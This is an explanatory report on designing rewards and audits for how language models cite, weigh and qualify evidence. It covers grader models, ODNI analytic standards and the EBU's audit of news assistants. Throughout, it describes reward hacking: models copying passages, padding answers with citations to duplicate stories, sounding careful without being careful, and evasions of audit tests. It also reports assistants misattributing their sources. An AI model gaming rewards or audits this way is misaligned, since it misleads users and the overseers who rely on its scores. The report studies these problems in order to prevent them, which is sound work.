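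The panel counted a requirement as met only if all three models agreed, so it would probably have given lower scores than a single grader even before training. The warning sign is a gap between the two scores that widens during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by having a stronger grader score answers to tasks outside the training set at regular intervals. It also proposes changing the scoring criteria during training so that a model can't score well by using a fixed template.

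A grader's instructions matter too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its grader to call a statement fully supported if the passage supports "most information" in it and the two are "almost identical". Under that rule, a claim about low-dose aspirin could pass even if the passage left out when to start taking it, and copying the passage would be the safest way to pass. The citation reward also weights format at 0.4 and content at 0.6, so neatly formatted citations that support nothing could still earn up to 0.4.

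### Matching the citation an author chose

A developer can avoid a grader model by rewarding a model for making the same choice as a human author. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, removed a citation from a passage in a computer science paper and had a model search for the missing source. The model could take up to five actions, such as running a search or reading a paper. It then had to select one of the papers it had found, so it couldn't invent a source. The reward was 1 if it chose the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise.

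Training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 350 passages raised its accuracy on 299 passages from newer papers from 49.4% to 59.8%. Its accuracy on biomedical papers also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%, although it had trained only on computer science. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, scored 72.0% on the computer science passages.

Most of the improvement came from better searching. After training, the right paper appeared in the search results 68% of the time, up from 59%. When it appeared, the model chose it 88% of the time, up from 84%. For a passage about models refusing harmful requests, for example, the untrained model ended up searching for cognitive psychology, while the trained model kept to the passage's terms and found the paper immediately.

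Choi and colleagues tried adding a bonus of 0.1 to the reward whenever the right paper appeared in the search results, even if the model then chose a different one. With the same 350 passages, the bonus lowered accuracy to 52.0%. With 1,000 passages, accuracy was about the same with or without it.

The reward is easy to compute and hard to game, but it measures whether the model chose the same source as the author, not whether that source supports the claim. In a check of 100 test passages, the cited paper directly supported only 68 and merely provided background for another 20. For 15 of the passages, reviewers could identify another source that would plausibly have fitted, but a model that chose it would normally score zero. Training on authors' choices is therefore a good way to teach a model to find sources, but it needs a separate test of whether those sources support the claim.

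### Evidence from several sources

Neither support nor agreement with an author shows whether two sources are independent. Zhao and colleagues built a reward that covers this. Their grader reads the question, all the retrieved pages and the answer, and then works through six checks in order:

1. The main claim cites a relevant page that exists.
2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. Those pages trace back to at least two separate origins.
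4. The answer doesn't overlook a conflict between sources.
5. The answer doesn't overstate or understate what the sources agree on or, if they conflict, says which source supports which position.
6. If the sources conflict, the answer gives proper weight to their authority and date.

An answer's score is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes every check that applies.

Real answers were poor training material for the grader because few reached the later checks. Zhao and colleagues therefore planted documents in real search results to create copies and conflicts, and rewrote the answers to fail at chosen points. A simple rule based on date format, length and tidiness found 90.5% of the first planted documents with no false alarms, so a grader could have learned to recognise planted documents instead of judging the evidence. The researchers then matched the planted documents'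 format to that of the surrounding pages.

Qwen3-4B learned to score answers from a larger model's written judgments and then through reinforcement learning. The share of test answers it scored exactly right rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from a fixed set of retrieved pages. An independent grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after this training.

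| First check failed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevant citation | 36% | 4% |
| 2. Two supporting pages | 8% | 1% |
| 3. Separate origins | 24% | 34% |
| 4. Noticing conflict | 12% | 21% |
| 5. Fair summary or attribution | 10% | 24% |
| 6. Weighing the conflict | 4% | 6% |
| None | 5% | 10% |

The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that passed the first four checks rose from 19% to 40%. The improvement is real, but part of it came simply from the model starting to cite relevant pages.

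The share of answers whose sources all had the same origin rose, and the reward may have encouraged this. Zhao and colleagues calculated the reward as (score − 1)/6. An answer that cites one page fails the second check and gets 1/6. If it also cites a copy of the same story, it fails the third check instead and gets 2/6. An answer about the cause of the Velm flood would get twice the reward for citing six stories that all rely on the dam company as for citing one of them. The independent grader could not detect this flaw because it used the same six checks.

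Some of the rise has an innocent explanation. Answers that stopped failing the first two checks had to receive some other score, and for some questions all the retrieved evidence came from one origin, so no honest answer could score above 3, even if it told the reader that its sources were copies. A developer could fix this by giving the same reward for citing one source as for citing several copies of it, and by adding a bonus for telling the reader that the copies share an origin.

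The reward also did not depend on whether answers were true. That kept the experiment clean, but a developer would need to add a test of accuracy before using the reward in a product.

### Written specifications

AI companies also set out in plain language how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be truthful, admit uncertainty, and convey no more or less confidence than it has. It also says Claude should be sceptical of unreliable websites and, when helping a journalist, should source and check facts as an excellent journalist would.

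OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it dropped much of its detailed style guidance. An earlier version had ranked answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

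That ranking doesn't determine how large the penalty for a confident wrong answer should be, so the reward must specify it. Penalties of 1 point and 9 points both fit the ranking, but under the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, a model gains by answering when it is more than 50% sure with the first penalty and only when it is more than 90% sure with the second.

A written specification can cover far more situations than a reward formula can. An instruction to work like a good journalist applies even to questions nobody foresaw, such as whether a report on a dam should mention that a source once worked for the dam company. Companies seldom publish their reward formulas, but the public can read the specifications, so a user who finds a fabricated quotation can point to the sentence that forbids it.

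A specification changes a model's behaviour only through training or through instructions given when it answers. Anthropic, for example, uses its constitution in training. If a developer has a grader model judge answers against such a document, the grader's verdict becomes the reward, and the model may learn to sound careful without being careful. A specification is most useful for deciding what to reward and for checking afterwards whether the reward produced the intended behaviour.

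### Which norms a reward can measure

The table sorts the seven norms from the easiest to the hardest to turn into a reward.

| Norm | What a reward can score | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| State your uncertainty | Stated probability against the known answer | Questions that nobody has settled |
| Name the source | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Whether a more original source exists |
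| Say how you know | The stated basis against the log | Whether an opened page really led to the claim |
| Get independent confirmation | Whether the cited pages share a known origin | Common sources that leave no trace in the text |
| Answer challenges and correct errors | Whether the model changes its answer only for good evidence | Users who received the error earlier |
| Describe how good the source is | Whether the description is true | Whether it includes the fact that matters most |
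| Show that your method is reliable | Whether the model reports its tested error rate correctly | Whether the test fits the question |

Expressing uncertainty is the easiest of these norms to use as a training target, because scoring it takes only arithmetic once the answer is known. Naming a source is nearly as easy, since a program can check that the cited page exists, but judging whether the page supports the claim requires a grader that makes mistakes.

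Training on the next three norms requires exercises that the developer controls. To score "from memory" labels, the developer can compare them with a record of every page the model saw. To score whether the model recognises independent sources, it can plant copies whose origin it knows. It can also script a user who challenges the 1974 date, sometimes with a real gauge record and sometimes only by insisting, and reward the model for changing its answer only when the record justifies it. A model that does well in these exercises may still do worse on the open web, where copies are harder to recognise and users argue in less predictable ways.

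Describing a source well is harder to reward, because the right facts to include depend on what a particular reader needs to know.

Showing that a method is reliable is the hardest norm to reward, because reliability is a property of many answers and a reward scores them one at a time or in small groups. Training can make a model more accurate and teach it to quote an error rate when a user asks. Someone still has to measure that rate, and measure it again after training has changed the model.

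## Using evidence norms as audit criteria

To measure how often a trained model breaks a norm, an auditor must be able to recognise a breach. US intelligence agencies have years of practice at this because ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, requires each agency to grade its own reports.

### How consistently people grade evidence

ODNI itself also grades a sample of each agency's reports (Bishop, *Benchmarking Best Practices*, 2024). Graders mark each report on a four-point scale for each of nine standards, such as describing sources and expressing uncertainty. Bishop writes that scores have steadily improved. But ODNI and the agencies award the marks, so the improvement may partly reflect analysts learning what graders like. Some critics call the exercise a relic of a time when agencies mass-produced reports, though Bishop says many of them still prefer the standards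 to what came before.

Outsiders have little information to work with. The document describing the ODNI rating scale did not seem to be public when van Gelder wrote *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (2019). The DoD Inspector General (2023) has examined how three military intelligence centres and Cyber Command train people in the standards and apply them.

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, point out that this kind of grading rests on three assumptions:

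1. Different graders apply the standards consistently.
2. Reports that score well are well reasoned.
3. Well-reasoned reports reach more accurate judgments.

In tests of the assumptions about consistency and reasoning, a little training made novice graders agree more with each other and with experts. How the marks were added up also greatly affected the results.

The same three researchers and seven colleagues published a further test in 2019. Fifteen people who held or were studying for higher degrees in the humanities spent four days grading 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They first practised together until they seemed to read the criteria in the same way. The researchers measured the reliability of the grades on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three raters, which counts as good,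 and 0.90 for the average of all 15. The researchers advised agencies to use at least three raters per report.

A standard formula predicts this improvement. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the share of the variation in one rater's marks that comes from real differences between reports. The rest, 1 − *r*, comes from the rater's own quirks. Averaging over *k* raters keeps the variation from real differences and divides the variation from quirks by *k*, so the share from real differences becomes *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which is the same formula in another form. With *r* = 0.4, three raters give 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 and six give 2.4/3 = 0.80.

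The formula assumes that raters' mistakes are independent. Some of the 15 complained that the criteria gave a report credit just for having headings that separated its information, even if they separated it poorly. Raters who all followed that rule would agree with each other and still be wrong about the report. An auditor who runs the same grader model three times has this problem too, because the runs share most of their mistakes.

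Removing an unreliable criterion can improve reliability about as much as adding raters. Dropping the least reliable criterion, which concerned the use of charts and other visuals, raised reliability with three raters from 0.61 to 0.76. Doubling the number of raters to six instead raised it to 0.77.

Neither study tested whether better reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The 2019 raters used a criterion called accuracy, but they graded it by whether a report's judgments were unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, which they could do without knowing how events turned out. A report could therefore get top marks and be wrong, so an audit based on evidence norms needs a separate test of accuracy.

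### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC carried out one of the largest audits of AI answers about the news, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They marked a problem as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or seriously weaken the aspect of the answer being graded.

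| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had the worst sourcing and the fewest significant factual errors. Someone who saw only the first column might think it got three-quarters of its answers wrong. It also pulled up the averages, and without it the share of answers with significant sourcing problems would have been 18%. (The EBU's own headline figure for accuracy is 20%, because it includes misquotations. Gemini did worst on those.)

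Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It made a wrong or uncheckable claim about its sources in 54%, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to a different outlet. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

The other assistants had subtler problems. Finland's Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked why the Gulf of Mexico was becoming the "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but used only three, and one of the unused pages was a 2012 story about mumps. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

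The study's design may have made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which could lead a model to credit NPR with things it had found elsewhere. The EBU notes that assistants still used other outlets, but that doesn't rule out this effect. Broadcasters also compete with AI companies for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names keeps journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still be hard on all four.

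Other features of the study could have made the results look better. The broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. Project teams rechecked the problems journalists had marked as significant, which removes false alarms but doesn't find problems the journalists missed. The EBU gives no figure for how often two journalists would have agreed on the same answer.

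A different set of 30 questions could have produced a very different headline figure. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

The answers date from May and June 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's assistants. Performance was already improving then. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier round. The organisers wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Meanwhile, the share of people who use chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in the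 Reuters Institute's annual surveys.

### Narrower audits

Most other audits test one or two norms. The Tow Center checked whether tools could identify an article, NewsBench scores the kinds of sources they cite, and Full Fact looked at whether answers stay the same from day to day.

In September, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were providing content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). A count of such citations needs careful reading because an answer may cite a state outlet to show what the Kremlin claims, which is good sourcing, or repeat the claim as fact.

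Some failures appear only in longer conversations. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgment. Gradual or sympathetic questioning could lead a model to accept harmful material it had at first rejected. An audit that asks each question once, in a new chat, would miss such failures.

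### Holding AI to the intelligence standards

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of ODNI's nine standards: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and considering alternatives. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, imagines a tool summarising a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The surveillance team saw the suspect drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. The tool should report those details before it describes the driving as evasive, and cite a source for what evasive driving looks like.

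His example also suggests a good test. If a new report shows that someone else was driving the car, the tool should change its conclusion about the suspect. An auditor can run this test on any set of documents by adding one page that undermines an assumption and checking whether the conclusion changes.

McMahon sets out requirements but reports no test results. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* likewise presents the problem as an open research question posed by an Air Force intelligence unit. The unit notes that the same input can produce different outputs, so checking an answer once isn't enough.

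The closest thing to a result comes from cybersecurity. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests models on the work of analysts who track hackers. The models sort 488 articles by relevance, search for more detail, and draft a report that names the likely attacker and gives a confidence level. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models sorted articles adequately but that none named attackers acceptably in complex cases. Some of the models tested were of GPT-4's class, which is now old, so current models may do much better. The survey attributes the scoring to analysts, but GPT-4o did at least some of it using written criteria.

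Since December 2024, a supplement to the sourcing directive, ICS 206-01, has set out how US intelligence analysts should cite generative AI in their reports. It covers publicly available information, data that agencies buy from companies, and open-source intelligence.

A citation to a chatbot shows readers that a machine produced the words, but the chatbot is seldom the original source. If an analyst asks a chatbot for the death toll on the Velm and it opens the emergency agency's report, the analyst should read and cite that report, because the sourcing directive calls for the most original usable source. Citing the AI matters most when the model produces something that no page contains, such as a summary of 400 local news stories. An auditor would then need the prompt, the model version, the date and a saved copy of the output, because running the same prompt again may produce a different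 summary.

McMahon wants human analysts to remain responsible for their assessments, however much AI they use. An auditor can then question the analyst, while the user of a public chatbot has no equivalent person to question.

### Choosing the questions

An auditor of a public assistant first has to decide whether to count unsupported claims or answers that contain them. If 5% of a system's claims lack support and each answer makes ten claims, about 40% of its answers will contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming the errors fall at random (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). Both figures would be accurate, so a company and its critics could truthfully report very different error rates for the same system.

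The auditor then needs two sets of questions. The first should be a random sample of users' actual questions, which shows how often the system fails in ordinary use. The EBU came close to this by starting from popular searches, though it kept only questions that its members had covered. The second set should target known weaknesses, such as accepting false premises. NPR's test of foreign propaganda included a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to Abu-Fadel. The auditor should report results for the two sets separately, because a combined average would not show the failure rate for either.

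Auditors should also keep the questions secret until the audit is over and include some new ones each time. Otherwise a developer can train the system on them. A system that does much better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty was probably trained on the old ones.

### How many answers to check

Suppose the auditor expects about 5% of answers to fail and wants an estimate within two percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence. The number of answers needed is roughly

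*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected failure rate and *d* is the margin. With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.02, the auditor needs about 456 answers. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many, about 1,825.

If an audit's pass mark is "no more than 5% of answers may fail", a system with a true failure rate of 6% will sometimes pass by luck. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% should allow at most 14 failures in 456 answers, or about 3%. A system then needs a true failure rate well below 5% to be likely to pass, which gives developers a reason to pay for larger audits.

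These figures are for 456 unrelated questions. If the auditor instead asks 57 questions eight times each, the answers to any one question will tend to succeed or fail together. The sample is equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) independent answers, where *m* is the number of answers per question and *c* is the correlation between answers to the same question, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 8 and *c* = 0.3, the 456 answers are equivalent to about 147, and the margin grows from 2 points to 3.5.

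The EBU's 2,709 answers cover only 30 questions, with about 90 answers to each. They show fairly precisely how the assistants handled those questions, but they are much weaker evidence of how the assistants handle news questions in general.

### Correcting for the grader

An auditor can check 456 answers by hand, but will probably use a grader model for several thousand. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up a grader, on essays, biology tasks and attempts to get harmful answers out of models. Giving the grader a single written rubric worked best, cutting its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with basic graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria worked less well. In several cases, the simple grader matched or beat non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. But none of the tasks involved checking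 citations, and Dev and colleagues advise testing any grader against experts before using it.

That comparison with experts should produce two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 12% of a system's answers. The estimated true failure rate is

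(flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

If 93 of 1,000 answers are bad, the grader flags about 75 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 907 good ones, or about 45. More than a third of the 120 flagged answers are therefore good, so the auditor shouldn't publish them as a list of failures before a person has checked them.

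The correction depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the true specificity were 90%, the same 12% would imply a failure rate of only 2.9%. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within two points takes roughly 456 answers that experts have judged good, so a poor check of the grader can make the result of an otherwise careful audit wrong. Even the most lenient grader that Leung and colleagues tested would flag about 18% of the citations from a perfect system.

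The correction also widens the margin of error. With 456 answers, the margin around 12% is about three percentage points, and dividing by 0.75 increases it to four. Uncertainty about the grader's accuracy widens it further.

An auditor who can pay for some expert review can avoid much of this. In the example of 1,000 answers, experts could check all 120 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 880 that passed. If four of the 200 were bad, the auditor would estimate about 18 bad answers among the 880 and add them to those confirmed among the 120. This works even if the grader performs differently on this system than it did in earlier tests.

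### Tests for the seven norms

The table gives one test for each norm. The pass marks are suggestions for a general-purpose assistant, and a hospital would want stricter ones.

| Norm | Test | Records needed | Pass mark | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the source | Read each cited page and check that it supports the claim; count claims that need a source and have none | Answers and saved copies of cited pages | 95% of citations support their claims; 90% of claims that need support have it | Making few claims, or copying the page |
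| Say how you know | Compare the stated or implied basis of each claim with the log | Every page, excerpt and tool result the system saw | At most 2% of claims contradict the log | Writing from memory, then opening a page that agrees |
| Get independent confirmation | Plant copies and genuinely separate reports; ask how many origins a claim has | Planted pages with known origins | 90% right on copies and 90% on separate reports | Never calling anything confirmed |
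| Describe how good the source is | Have experts choose in advance the fact about each source that matters most; look for it in the answer | The experts' list and ownership records | Present and correct in 90% of cases | Long stock descriptions that bury the fact |
| State your uncertainty | Compare stated probabilities with the truth | About 2,000 questions with known answers | Calibration error below 0.05, and a better Brier score than giving every answer the same confidence | Answering only easy questions |
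| Show that your method is reliable | Repeat the provider's accuracy test with new questions of the same kinds | Version, settings, date and results for each kind of question | No drop beyond what chance explains | Testing an easier mix, or a different version from the one on sale |
| Answer challenges and correct errors | Challenge right and wrong answers, with and without evidence; report known errors | Transcripts, complaints and the error log | Corrects 90% of errors when shown good evidence; abandons at most 2% of right answers without any; fixes serious errors within a week | Fixing only the exact question that the auditor reported |

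Several marks come in pairs because a system could pass either one alone with a useless strategy. For example, a system that labelled every set of pages as copies would catch all the planted copies but fail on the separate reports. For the same reason, an auditor should also record how many of the user's questions each answer covers.

The 95% mark for citations is slightly stricter than the 92% or so that medical authors achieve when only major errors count. None of the leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested came near 95%, although their grader was harsh.

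A single test can't cover everything a norm requires. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 14 ways in which sourcing alone can go wrong, including links that don't exist, irrelevant pages and satire presented as fact. In one of its examples, Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The answer accurately cited a 2023 news story and would pass a test of support, but Sweden had joined in 2024. The auditor should therefore record each source's date and check whether the facts have changed since.

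### Scoring the flood answer

An auditor can't judge one answer against a 95% mark, but can add its claims to the count. Examples are the original answer about the Velm, which made four claims, and the later version, which labelled the basis of each claim.

The original scores zero out of three on naming sources, leaving aside the forecast, which is the system's own inference. The labelled version does a little better because a reader could find the emergency agency's report from the description, but "a news story" is too vague to look up and the 1974 date still has no source.

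The original version does not state the basis for its claims. If unmarked claims normally come from pages that the system opened, two of the four claims fail this criterion because the date and the forecast contradict the log. All four pass in the labelled version.

The source of the rainfall claim runs the dam, and an expert would probably say this is what readers most need to know about the source. The labelled version includes this fact, which the original leaves out.

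The auditor can't score the other four norms from the answer alone. Testing confirmation requires search results with planted copies. Testing calibration and reliability requires many more questions, since one dry year wouldn't show that "unlikely" was the right word. To test how the system handles a challenge, the auditor has to dispute the 1974 date, once with a gauge record and once without.

Adding three good links would give the labelled version full marks on everything the auditor can score from a single answer, but it could still be wrong about the flood. If it gave the date as 1974, as its linked page did, and the gauge records showed 1968, it would pass every test of support, and only a check against those records would find the error.
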